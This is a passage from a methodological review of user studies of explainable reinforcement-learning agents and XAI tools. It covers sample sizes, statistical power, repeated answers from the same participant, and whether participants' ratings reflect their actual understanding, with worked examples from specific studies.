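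Studies like this can find faults in an agent. One person is enough to discover a fault, because others can confirm it by checking the agent. Wells and Bednarz report that the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues showed that an agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* was not tracking the ghosts, and that one playing *Frostbite* tracked the player and the goal but not the platforms it had to land on.

Specialists are also good at noticing when a tool lacks a function they need. A developer might point out, for example, that the tool can't compare two versions of an agent side by side. Lay participants would be unlikely to notice this, because they have never had to decide which version to keep.

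A test with three people shows much less about how easy a tool is to use. If a chart confuses one user in ten, there is a 73% chance that it will confuse none of the three. Even if all three complete a task, the success rate among similar users could be well under half.

The experts who tested DQNViz had also helped design it, so they had learned how it worked as it was being built and had influenced which behaviours it searched for. Their tests therefore can't show whether a new user could work out what the charts mean and where to begin, which is often the hardest part of using a complicated tool.

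Wells and Bednarz conclude that it is not yet known whether non-experts can use DQNViz. A more important gap is the lack of tests with deep-learning developers who did not help design it, since the tool is meant for developers. Researchers could give developers from another laboratory an agent with a known fault and compare how many find the fault with and without the tool. The co-designers would still be useful earlier, for deciding what the tool should do.

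### Does background predict accuracy?

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) appears to have found that participants' background makes no difference. The researchers recruited 100 people through Prolific and asked them to identify an agent's goal in *Ms. Pac-Man* from explanations of its decisions. Each person answered 16 questions with four possible goals. The researchers then used linear regression to predict people's accuracy from their knowledge of AI or the game, age, gender and level of education.

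The regression had an R² of 0.221, so these characteristics together accounted for 22.1% of the variation in people's scores. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between the predicted and actual scores, which would be a substantial relationship if it were real. Towers and colleagues conclude that no characteristic predicted performance, because a perfect prediction would give an R² of 1, but an R² well below 1 doesn't show that there is no relationship.

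It may not be real, because a regression can always use chance patterns to fit the data better. The more coefficients it has, the better it fits. The usual test is

$$F = \frac{R^2/k}{(1-R^2)/(n-k-1)}$$

where n is the number of people and k is the number of coefficients, not counting the constant. A larger F is stronger evidence of a relationship. The paper lists the characteristics but doesn't give k, which depends on how the researchers coded the answers. If they treated education as a number, it would need one coefficient. If they treated it as five separate categories, it would need four. The table compares two possible values of k.

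| Number of coefficients | Average R² from chance alone | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 5.3 | 0.0002 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.09 |

The characteristics clearly predict accuracy with five coefficients, but the result stops being significant at about 14 and is not significant with 15. Even a non-significant result wouldn't show that background is irrelevant. The paper needed to report the number of coefficients because the conclusion depends on it.

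Towers and colleagues also found that no characteristic had a variance inflation factor above five. The factor measures how closely one characteristic is related to the others. A low value means the regression can separate the effect of, say, age from that of education. It does not indicate whether either affects accuracy.

Even a complete regression table would leave some doubt, because luck has a large effect on a score from 16 questions. Scores ranged from one to nine correct answers, which is about the range that 100 equally able people would produce by chance. Much of the variation was therefore probably luck, which a person's background cannot predict. Knowledge of machine learning might make a real difference to people's ability and still explain only a small part of the variation in scores.

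The overall score could also hide a benefit of knowing machine learning that is limited to one explanation. The four explanations were videos, saliency maps, descriptions of the agent's next action, and a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps. Towers and colleagues describe the forecast as the most technical because readers need a basic idea of what a reward is. People who know machine learning might do better with the forecast but no better with the videos, and averaging the four would make the difference look smaller.

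Towers and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so other researchers could rerun the regression and report the number of coefficients. A separate analysis of the reward forecast would test more directly whether machine-learning knowledge helps, although a general Prolific sample may include too few people with that knowledge to give a clear answer.

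## How many participants are enough?

The number of participants a study needs depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. If they compare two equal groups, one with an explanation and one without, they need about 63 people in each for a good chance of detecting a moderate benefit, and about 175 for a small one. Groups of around 30 are common in studies of agents, and at that size only large benefits show up reliably.

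### Calculating a sample size

The effect size, d, is the true difference between the group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. Suppose both groups predict an agent's next move in eight situations, and the spread is 1.5 correct answers. An explanation that raises the average score by 0.75 correct answers then has a d of 0.5.

The measured difference will not be exactly 0.5, because each group contains some people who happen to be good or bad at the task. With n people per group, it varies around the true difference with a standard error of √(2/n), in the same units as d. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers accept a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which chance alone would produce one time in 20. If the true difference sat exactly on that line, half of all studies would miss it. Researchers usually aim for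 a statistical power of 80%, meaning that only a fifth of studies would miss it. For this, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the line, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

| True effect (d) | Share of the control group that an average person with the explanation outscores | People needed per group |
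|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 79% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 63 |
| 0.3 | 62% | 175 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 393 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. The formula assumes that the spread of scores is known, but researchers have to estimate it from the data, so an exact calculation adds about one participant per group.

These are numbers of usable participants. A team that expects to exclude one person in ten needs to recruit 70 per group to keep 63. Careless answers left in the data increase the required sample more than exclusions do, because they shrink the measured difference. If a third of the participants click at random, the team needs about 2.25 times as many people, even if the spread of scores stays the same.

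Testing whether an explanation helps novices more than experts also takes far more people. Such a study has four groups (novices and experts, each with and without the explanation) and compares two differences, each with its own chance error. If the benefit to novices exceeds the benefit to experts by 0.5 standard deviations, the study needs 126 people in each group, or 504 in total, whereas a two-group comparison with d = 0.5 needs 126 in total.

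### What the usual group sizes can detect

The same formula gives √(15.7/n) as the smallest effect that a study with n people per group can detect with 80% power. For 30 people per group, that is 0.72.

Many studies have four conditions, which gives six possible pairs to compare. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across all six is roughly a quarter. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.64, and the smallest detectable effect with 30 people per group rises from 0.72 to 0.90.

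Some studies of agents have had even smaller groups. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed people an agent's behaviour at moments when the choice of action matters most. They tested 72 people in six conditions with the video game *Pong*, and 60 people in three conditions with a driving simulator. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, analysed data from 115 people in four conditions to test COViz, which shows what would have followed from an action the agent did not take. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) had 147 people predict an agent's actions from a summary of its policy, with two groups for each of two tasks. The table also includes *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an XAI study that was not about agents.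 Its researchers calculated their sample size in advance.

| Study | People per group | Smallest detectable d, one comparison | Smallest detectable d, all pairs with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, *Pong* | 12 | 1.14 | 1.54 |
| Huang and colleagues, driving | 20 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| Amitai and colleagues, first study | 27–31 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.89–0.95 |
| Madumal and colleagues, StarCraft II | 30 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
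| Anderson and colleagues | About 31 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| *Exploring Computational User Models* | 35–39 | About 0.65 | One pair per task |
| *Explanation Navigator* | About 53 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The figures apply to comparisons between separate groups of people, and an exact calculation would be slightly stricter for the smallest groups. Small studies can still find significant differences, as Madumal and colleagues did with 30 people per group. But any of the studies of agents in the table could easily have missed a moderate benefit from an explanation.

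Small samples are also common in healthcare, where participants are often harder to recruit. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found purely quantitative studies with as few as three participants. Twenty-one had 16 or fewer, and the researchers acknowledged the sample size as a limitation in only six of those. Sometimes studies report no statistical analyses that readers could use to judge the sample size. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance*, requiring such analyses would have excluded almost half of the saliency-map studies it covers.

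### What "no significant difference" means

With 30 people in each of two groups, a study has a 49% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations and a 21% chance of detecting one of 0.3. Researchers who test a moderately useful explanation on 60 people will therefore find no significant difference about half the time.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a result is. If the measured difference is 0.2 standard deviations with 30 people per group, the 95% interval runs from −0.31 to 0.71, so the explanation may do some harm, make no difference or help a good deal. A reader who sees only "not significant" may conclude that it makes no difference.

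The *Pong* study by Huang and colleagues shows how a small sample can make a result hard to interpret. Participants who saw the agent take a wrong action at a critical moment trusted it much less than those who saw only correct behaviour (p < 0.0001). Ratings were not significantly lower among participants for whom the agent's set of critical moments left out an important one or included an unimportant one. The researchers suggest that these participants gave the agent the benefit of the doubt because *Pong* is so simple. But with 12 people per condition, the study had only about one chance in five of detecting an effect of 0.5, so the small sample explains the result just as well.

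Amitai and colleagues accurately report that COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly (p = 0.22), but this is not evidence that the two work equally well.

To show that two explanations are equally good for practical purposes, researchers must decide how large a difference they can ignore, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If they can ignore differences of up to 0.2 standard deviations, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference has to fit between −0.2 and 0.2. Even when the measured difference is zero, that takes about 190 people per group.

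### Why significant results from small studies are often too large

Suppose an explanation has a true effect of 0.3 and many teams test it, each with 30 people per group. At this sample size, a difference has to reach 0.51 to be significant, so every team that reports a significant benefit will overstate it by at least two thirds. The average effect among those teams is about 0.65, more than twice the true effect. With 175 people per group, the average among significant results is 0.34, close to the true 0.3.

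This can happen without any dishonesty, simply because researchers and journals prefer to publish significant results. The error can then spread to later work. A team that relies on the published effect of 0.65 will calculate that it needs 38 people per group. With that many, its chance of detecting the true effect of 0.3 is 26%, and if it finds nothing, it may mistakenly conclude that the first team did something wrong.

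Measuring many outcomes on a small sample adds to the problem. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people compared two ways of summarising the behaviour of a team of agents and rated each on seven scales. The new method did better on one scale, completeness (p ≤ 0.04). If the methods were equally good and the scales independent, there would be a 30% chance of at least one of the seven p-values falling below 0.05. Ratings by the same person tend to be correlated, which lowers that figure somewhat. But a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.007, so this is weak evidence that the new summaries were more complete.

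### Many answers are not many participants

Researchers often ask each person many questions, then analyse the answers as if each came from a different person, as Singh and colleagues did. This overstates the evidence, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. For example, someone who has misunderstood the task will probably get most of the questions wrong.

The correlation between two answers from the same person, ρ, measures this resemblance. If everyone gives m answers, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

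$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Each answer contributes its own variation plus the variation it shares with the same person's other m − 1 answers. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would provide the same precision.

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, software that infers what a language model was rewarded for during training and describes it as a list of objectives, such as making responses longer. For each objective, it also selects examples of how the model's responses changed. To test these examples, the researchers recruited 20 MTurk workers. In each trial, a worker saw four examples and chose the matching objective from four options. The workers gave 400 answers, which the paper describes as evenly split between examples Obj-Disco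 had selected and random ones.

The workers were right 39.9% of the time with Obj-Disco's examples and 25.5% with the random ones; guessing would give 25%. (The split cannot have been exactly 200 each, since 79 correct answers out of 200 would be 39.5% and 80 would be 40.0%.) In one-tailed binomial tests, the score was significantly better than guessing with Obj-Disco's examples (p < 0.001) but not with the random ones (p = 0.462).

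A binomial test assumes that answers are independent, but each worker gave 20 on average, and the paper describes no correction for repeated answers. It also does not report ρ, the correlation between answers from the same worker. If we assume ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the 400 answers carry about as much information as 138 independent ones. That number would be about 205 if ρ were 0.05 and about 60 if ρ were 0.3.

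Obj-Disco's advantage over guessing remains after this correction. If each worker gave ten answers about Obj-Disco's examples, those 200 answers would be worth about 105 independent ones at ρ = 0.1, and a score of 39.9% would still be far above chance (p ≈ 0.0002). It is less certain that Obj-Disco's examples are better than random ones, because the researchers compared each score with guessing but did not report a test comparing the two scores. If every worker saw both kinds of example, as the description suggests, differences between workers largely cancel out and the 14-point gap is convincing. If half of the workers saw one kind and half the other, the p-value for the gap would be about 0.07 at ρ = 0.1.

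Repeated answers matter more in another study in the same paper. Sixteen workers each chose 30 times which of four models responded most like a reference model, giving 480 choices in total. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives about 171 times, and the one trained on objectives from a simpler method about 130 times. The paper reports this difference as significant (p < 0.010, after correction for multiple comparisons). A simple test of 171 against 130 gives p ≈ 0.02 if every choice is independent, and p ≈ 0.23 if ρ is 0.1. A few workers with consistent preferences could have produced the difference.

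The driving study by Huang and colleagues has a subtler form of the problem. Sixty people rated how likely they were to take control from each of two agents in seven critical situations, giving 840 answers. The analysis allowed for some people taking control more often than others, but not for some people distinguishing more sharply between the good agent and the worse one. The test of whether critical states helped people tell the agents apart (p = 0.005) therefore had 777 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information it assumed. An analysis based on one difference per person would have had 57.

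Asking each person more questions measures that person more precisely, but the benefit is limited. At ρ = 0.1, 20 people can never provide more than the equivalent of 200 independent answers, however many questions they answer. To avoid treating one person's answers as independent, researchers can give each person a single average score and compare people, or use a mixed-effects model, which estimates differences between people along with the effect of the explanation. *Explanation Navigator* used such a model for its measure of understanding.

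### How often do researchers justify their samples?

The fullest evidence comes from *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, in which Peters and Carman examined 220 papers with XAI user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 126 were quantitative, 27 were qualitative and 67 were mixed. They excluded papers that didn't state their sample size or had five or fewer participants, so the review probably understates the problem.

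In 194 of the papers (88.2%), the researchers did not justify the number of participants. The reviewers accepted even a rule of thumb or a limited budget as a justification, as well as a power analysis, consistency with earlier studies or, for interviews, stopping when nothing new came up. None of the 27 qualitative papers gave any of these reasons. Only 11 papers (5%) described their research as preliminary, which might have excused the omission.

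Among the 126 quantitative papers, 111 (88.1%) reported no power analysis. Peters and Carman describe these papers as giving no justification at all for their sample size, but some may have given a different reason. Their appendix also counts 36 justified samples among the 206 peer-reviewed papers, which is an error, since the full set of 220 has only 26. Another line of the appendix implies 25, which is more plausible and would not change the overall result.

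Papers with a justification for their sample size had significantly larger samples (p = 0.009). If someone picked one paper of each kind at random, the one with a justification would have the larger sample about 66% of the time. Teams with more money or more statistical training may be more likely both to write a justification and to recruit more people, so this doesn't show that writing one leads researchers to recruit more.

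Peters and Carman also classified the papers' conclusions. They called a paper "unrestricted" if it made claims about people or users in general, or about all contexts and times, and "restricted" if it kept to its participants or a specific population. They classed 150 papers (68.2%) as unrestricted, of which 127 had no sample-size justification. But their figures imply that unrestricted papers justified their samples more often (23 of 150, or 15%) than restricted ones did (3 of 70, or 4%).

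Broad claims might be reasonable if they came from larger studies. Among the quantitative papers, those with unrestricted conclusions did not have significantly larger samples (p = 0.061), which Peters and Carman take as a sign that many of the conclusions lacked support. But this is another inconclusive null result. The correlation was 0.168, with a 95% interval from −0.013 to 0.337, so a modest link is quite possible. Among the peer-reviewed papers alone, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.205, and significant (p = 0.027). In any case, a large sample of American crowd workers would not justify a claim about people everywhere.

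The finding on technical background is stronger. In 107 of the 152 papers that tested only lay users, researchers gave no sign of having asked about participants' technical knowledge. They still drew unrestricted conclusions in 84 of those 107 papers (78.5%). Such a paper may say that "users" understood an explanation even though it is unknown how many of them were programmers.

### Is one broad sentence an overgeneralisation?

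The 68.2% figure depends on a strict rule. A paper counted as unrestricted if it made a single broad claim about the results in its abstract, results, discussion or conclusion, even if the rest was careful. Peters and Carman argue that authors revise their papers many times, so any broad claim that remains must be one they stand by.

That overestimates how consistently authors edit. Suppose a paper has 20 sentences about its results, and its authors word 95% of such sentences carefully. If slips are independent, about 64% of these papers will have at least one sentence that is too broad, and the rule would class them as unrestricted. The rule is also more likely to class longer papers this way, because they have more sentences that could be too broad.

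Some of the distinctions are slight. One example of an unrestricted claim about agents is that "human users tend to favor explanations about policy rather than about single actions". The suggested correction changes "tend" to "tended" but keeps "human users". The past tense is more accurate, but few readers would draw a different conclusion.

The two reviewers at least applied the rule consistently. They agreed well with each other, and substantially with two outsiders who applied it to a quarter of the papers. The count is therefore good evidence that broad wording is common, but weaker evidence that most researchers believe their results apply to everyone. Broad wording still matters, because many people read only the abstract, where one such sentence can seriously mislead them. A better measure would be whether a paper's main conclusion goes beyond its sample, and whether the paper states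 the limits anywhere.

### Following earlier studies

Some researchers justify their sample sizes by precedent. Amitai and colleagues write that their participant numbers align with previous user studies in explainable reinforcement learning, and cite two of them. A textbook chapter, *Sample size justification*, accepts precedent as one consideration, along with time and money, but says that some kind of power calculation is usually necessary. Following precedent keeps studies comparable, and an earlier study may show how much scores vary.

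But an earlier study's sample size is a good guide only if there were good reasons for choosing it. One of the two cited papers, by Huang and colleagues (2018), had 12 people per condition in one test and 20 in the other, gave no reason for either number and found several trends that weren't significant. COViz improved on this by using larger groups. The other paper, *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020), tested which facts people choose as subgoals when they summarise a policy. A sample large enough to reveal a common choice may be far too small to compare four explanations. If each new team copies the last, a field can settle on 30 people per group without anyone checking what a sample of that size can show.

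It is also unclear whether the COViz researchers based their sample size on earlier studies or noticed afterwards that it was similar, because the paper mentions the similarity after giving the numbers of participants left once some were excluded. Peters and Carman would count consistency with earlier studies as a justification only if it influenced the plan before data collection.

*Explanation Navigator* calculated its sample size by assuming a "medium" effect and setting power at 80%, which gave 53 people in each of six conditions, or 318 in total. The researchers recruited 320 through Prolific and kept 316. At $6.10 each, participants cost about $1,950 before fees, less than Anderson and colleagues paid their 124 laboratory participants. A calculated sample size can still depend on a guess, because "medium" is a statistical convention and isn't based on how much an explanation has to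 help before it is worth using.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) gives a better kind of reason for its sample size, because it lets readers know what the study could and couldn't detect. It tested whether computed scores can stand in for people's ratings, using 25 to 30 explanations from each data set. The paper states that this gives 80% power only for correlations of about 0.5 or more. It argues that this is enough for a first study, because a score would have to correlate strongly with people's judgments to replace them, and one that correlates below 0.3 would be of little use. A score with a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 might be useful, but the study would probably miss it.

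Sample sizes calculated from an earlier study's data can differ greatly from one data set to another. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which presents a framework for testing explanations on people, calculated required totals of 154 people for one data set and 22,395 for another. The paper attributes the difference to noisier results on the second data set. The larger number also means that the six conditions had scored almost the same on that data set. A team that gets such a result would do better to change the task than to recruit that many people.

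### When a small sample is enough

Small samples are fine for some purposes, such as a pilot study to check whether the instructions make sense, how long the task takes and whether the software works. If four of the first five people misread a chart, researchers can redraw it without testing more people. Problems arise when researchers later present the pilot's results as evidence that the explanation works.

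Interviews, by contrast, are meant to find out what people think and why. Researchers can stop when further interviews produce no new ideas, a point called saturation. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) describes eight qualitative studies with a median of 11 participants. If one user in five has a particular concern, 11 interviews have a 91% chance of including at least one person who has it. If only one in 20 has it, the chance is 43%. Eleven interviews are therefore good for finding common concerns but not for estimating how common they are. Researchers should also say how they decided to stop. If they stopped after two interviews in a row with nothing new, they could easily have missed a concern that one person in ten shares.

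Within-subjects studies need far fewer people. If r is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions, the total number of people needed is about 15.7(1 − r)/d². With r = 0.5 and d = 0.5, that is 32 people, compared with a total of 126 in two separate groups. Even if the two scores are uncorrelated (r = 0), the total is only 63, because each person provides a score in both conditions. The formula assumes that nothing people learn in one condition carries over to the other.

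Experts may be so rare or busy that a large sample is impossible. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists six ways to justify a sample size, including limited resources and testing nearly everyone in the population. If only 15 people operate a certain system, a study of 12 covers most of the intended users. Limited access explains why a sample is small, but it does not make the results more precise. Even a study in which eight experts each try both versions of an explanation can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

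Suppose three out of three experts complete a task with a tool, in a test about the size of the one for DQNViz. If the true success rate is p, the chance of three successes is p³. This falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, when p is 0.29. The result is therefore compatible with a tool that would leave about seven in ten similar users unable to complete the task. If every participant succeeds, a test needs 36 participants to put the lower limit above 90%.

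In very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. With 2,000 people per group, a study can detect an effect of 0.09. In the test of eight predictions, that is about an eighth of a correct answer, which is unlikely to matter to anyone who works with the agent.

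## Do participants' ratings show that they understood the agent?

Participants' ratings of an explanation are poor evidence that it helped them understand the agent. Four user studies of agents recorded both ratings and right answers. In three, the explanation that produced the most right answers was rated no higher than a less helpful alternative. In the fourth, the explanation that ranked second for right answers got the lowest ratings.

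### What the rating scales ask

Many researchers take their rating questions from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Participants rate how far they agree with statements about an explanation, usually from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, and researchers average the answers. Researchers use other questionnaires for other opinions, such as the NASA-TLX for mental workload. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues also wanted researchers to measure mental models, curiosity, trust and performance, so they did not mean satisfaction to substitute for these measures.

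Researchers often adapt the scale to their own study. Amitai and colleagues made the wording more specific and dropped items that didn't fit their test of COViz. Their version had a Cronbach's alpha above 0.9, which means that people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too. The items therefore measure much the same thing, but alpha doesn't show what they measure. Alpha would be just as high if everyone answered according to how much they had enjoyed the videos.

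Another problem with self-ratings is that people often overestimate how well they understand complicated systems. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes research by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding of an AI system lower after they had to apply that understanding. People can also underestimate how much their understanding has improved. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, showing people the inner workings of a model improved their objective understanding but did not significantly change their self-rated understanding.

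### Tasks with right answers

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should test whether an explanation changes what people can do, and they list tasks for doing so. They take their examples from their game with the soldier, the farmers and the skeletons.

- Predicting the next action. People choose what the soldier will do next, such as moving north or attacking. This is easy to score if there are only a few possible actions. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, and someone can predict many of them without knowing what they are for. A character halfway down a corridor will usually keep going.
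- Predicting the goal. Researchers train several agents in the same game with different reward functions, and people decide whether the soldier is trying to protect the farmer, kill skeletons or die as soon as possible. The right answer is certain because the researchers chose the reward. How hard the task is depends on the list of goals, since some are much easier to tell apart than others.
- Predicting the sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge. This suits long tasks, and it is often what a developer wants to know. However, Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal. Researchers may have to label the sub-goals by hand, and participants then lose points for disagreeing with the researchers, who could be wrong.
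- Predicting a counterfactual. People say what would have to change for the soldier to act differently, for example moving the farmer three squares closer. Researchers can check an answer by running the agent on the changed state. It takes far more computing to check that an answer is the smallest change that would work.
- Team performance. A person and an agent do a job together, and researchers record their score, their speed or how often they get in each other's way. This is closest to real use, but a skilled player can get a high score without reading the explanations.

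Some explanations give away the answers to the questions used to test understanding. If the explanation of a move is "the soldier is going north to protect the farmer", it makes no sense to ask people to predict the move, and asking for the soldier's goal is little better. A counterfactual explanation likewise answers the counterfactual question. Researchers who want to use such questions must either leave useful information out of the explanation or ask about situations that it doesn't cover.

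In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues asked participants which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. Some participants saw reward decompositions as bar charts, and one wrote about a Pac-Man agent that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". Participants with the charts did significantly better, but Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. The result shows that people without training can read these charts, but it doesn't show that they could predict how the agent would drive.

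### Four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues used goal prediction in their *Ms. Pac-Man* study. They trained four agents, each with its own reward function. One agent earned a point for every dot it ate, and another for every energy pill or ghost. The third earned half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so it learned to lose a life quickly. The researchers included the fourth goal to find out whether people can recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player, as developers sometimes must.

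The 100 Prolific participants lived in North America or the UK and received £5 for a median of 14 minutes' work. They answered four questions with each of the four explanations. For each question, they saw a game screen and an explanation of one agent's decision, chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. After each set of four questions, they rated the explanation. The table shows their results and ratings. The confidence column covers answers marked "confident" or "very confident".

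| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent at a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The videos were clearly the most useful. With them, 44 people got at least three of the four questions right, compared with about five expected from guessing. But the study had no control condition with ordinary recordings of play, which might have revealed the goals just as well. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can sometimes serve as a control. If we treat the next-action descriptions in this study as the control, the saliency maps did not help.

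Participants who saw reward forecasts were right 34.9% of the time, which was better than guessing mostly because of one goal. They identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and their accuracy for the other three goals works out at about 30%. Only the agent trying to lose a life had negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. To tell the other agents apart, people had to connect the size and timing of positive rewards with events in the game. Participants gave about 40 more right answers than they would have by guessing, and about 25 of those were for the agent with negative rewards. Even for that agent, about half of the answers were wrong, so many participants can't have understood the forecasts.

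A preference for one answer can also look like understanding. With the next-action descriptions, people correctly identified the agent's goal 46.5% of the time when the agent was trying to survive. But they chose "survive" in 36% of their answers across all agents with these descriptions, so they would have got many of the answers about that agent right without understanding it.

Towers and colleagues suggest that the saliency maps consistently misled people, because the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Guessing alone would produce that pattern about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence.

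### Confidence, ratings and accuracy

Participants were overconfident. They marked 859 of their 1,600 answers "confident" or "very confident", but 38% of these were right. Of the 273 answers they marked "unconfident" or "very unconfident", 29% were right. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the videos, where people were right 57% of the time when confident and 38% when not. With the next-action descriptions, they did slightly worse when confident (28% compared with 33%), though this difference could easily be due to chance.

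The ratings of whole explanations were also misleading. People thought they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but their answers with the descriptions were barely better than guesses. They rated the reward forecasts lowest on every measure, although their answers with the forecasts were the second most accurate. A researcher with only these ratings would have correctly ranked the videos first but wrongly recommended the next-action descriptions over the forecasts.

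Towers and colleagues also report that most of the ratings did not correlate with accuracy across participants. This is weaker evidence, because luck affects a score out of four even more than a total out of 16. Judging by how much scores varied with the videos, even a rating that matched people's real ability perfectly would correlate with their scores at only about 0.6. With 12 questions, the correlation would be about 0.8.

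The researchers make a similar criticism. If they ran the study again, they would consider showing each person three explanations and asking ten or twelve questions about each. They would also add attention checks and train the agents for longer, since the agents sometimes played badly. Several participants said that the survey or the explanations had confused them, so the researchers would improve the descriptions too. This confusion is the most serious problem, because if people couldn't follow the instructions for reading a saliency map, their low scores may be due more to the instructions than to the map.

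Towers and colleagues used no attention checks, and some of the low scores may have come from people who rushed. They found a correlation of 0.325 between the time people took and their accuracy, which is significant with 100 people (p ≈ 0.001), though they called it weak and concluded that slower participants were not significantly more accurate.

### Three studies with similar results

Towers and colleagues concluded that people performed poorly while feeling confident, and that their ratings had little or no correlation with their accuracy. They write that studies by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues reached the same conclusions, but those two papers support only part of this claim.

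Septon and colleagues ran tests with a driving game and Pac-Man, analysing data from 127 and 159 people respectively. Reward bars improved participants' accuracy in both games. In the driving game, the groups did not differ in confidence or satisfaction. In Pac-Man, average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 in the three groups that saw reward bars, selected clips or both, and 4.93 in the group that saw neither. People who saw reward bars were significantly more accurate than people who saw only selected clips, but they were no more satisfied.

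In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested counterfactual pictures of Pac-Man. For example, if an agent took a detour, the picture might show that it would have gone straight ahead if the ghost had not been there. Participants from MTurk had to identify what mattered most to each of three agents. They scored an average of 1.65 out of 3 with pictures from the new method, 1.18 with pictures from an older one and 0.80 with plain screenshots. Scores with the new pictures were significantly higher than with either alternative.

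The researchers in this study recruited 30 people for each condition. They kept all 30 who saw plain screenshots but only 23 of those who saw the new pictures, because they excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual picture. This rule could not apply to the control group. Even if all seven excluded people had scored zero, the average with the new pictures would have been 1.27, still well above 0.80.

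The group that did best was probably less satisfied than the control group. Huber and colleagues tested only whether the new pictures increased satisfaction, and got p = 0.996. A test in the opposite direction would give about 0.004. Some participants complained about visual glitches in the pictures, which may explain the low ratings. The two groups also rated different things, since the control group had seen only clean screenshots from the game.

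In both papers, better performance did not come with better ratings, which agrees with the results of Towers and colleagues. But neither paper reports a correlation between individual people's ratings and accuracy. Two groups can have the same average satisfaction even if, within each group, the people who understood more were also more satisfied. Huber and colleagues asked about satisfaction, not confidence, so their study can't show overconfidence. Performance was not always poor, either. Huber and colleagues report that people with reward bars in the study by Septon and colleagues reached 60% of the maximum score. Towers and colleagues wrongly say that the task in that study was to choose the better of two agents.

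In the COViz studies by Amitai and colleagues, participants judged the preferences of driving agents from videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken another action, from reward bars, or from both. In the first study, people who saw both were right 64% of the time, compared with 45% for reward bars alone, 42% for the videos alone and 31% for a summary of the agent's behaviour with no further explanation. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the summary-only group, which was the least accurate, gave the highest average rating, 5.4 out of 7.

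In the second study, 49 people used all three explanations and ranked them. They were most accurate with the combination (63%), yet 26 people ranked it last and 28 ranked the COViz videos first. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me". Everyone saw the combination last, so practice may have raised their accuracy with it, and tiredness may have lowered its ranking. The combination also gave the best results in the first study, where these order effects could not arise because each person saw only one kind of explanation.

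The small test of team summaries in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* had a similar outcome. Participants answered questions about coordination better with the new kind of summary but rated it higher on only one of seven scales. The paper suggests that they may have liked the older kind because it looked like a familiar flowchart.

### Testing against a placebo

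A real explanation gives people more to read or look at, takes up their time and suggests that the designers made an effort. Any of these could raise ratings, and a placebo explanation controls for all of them. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is a flawed test, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false makes people more satisfied.

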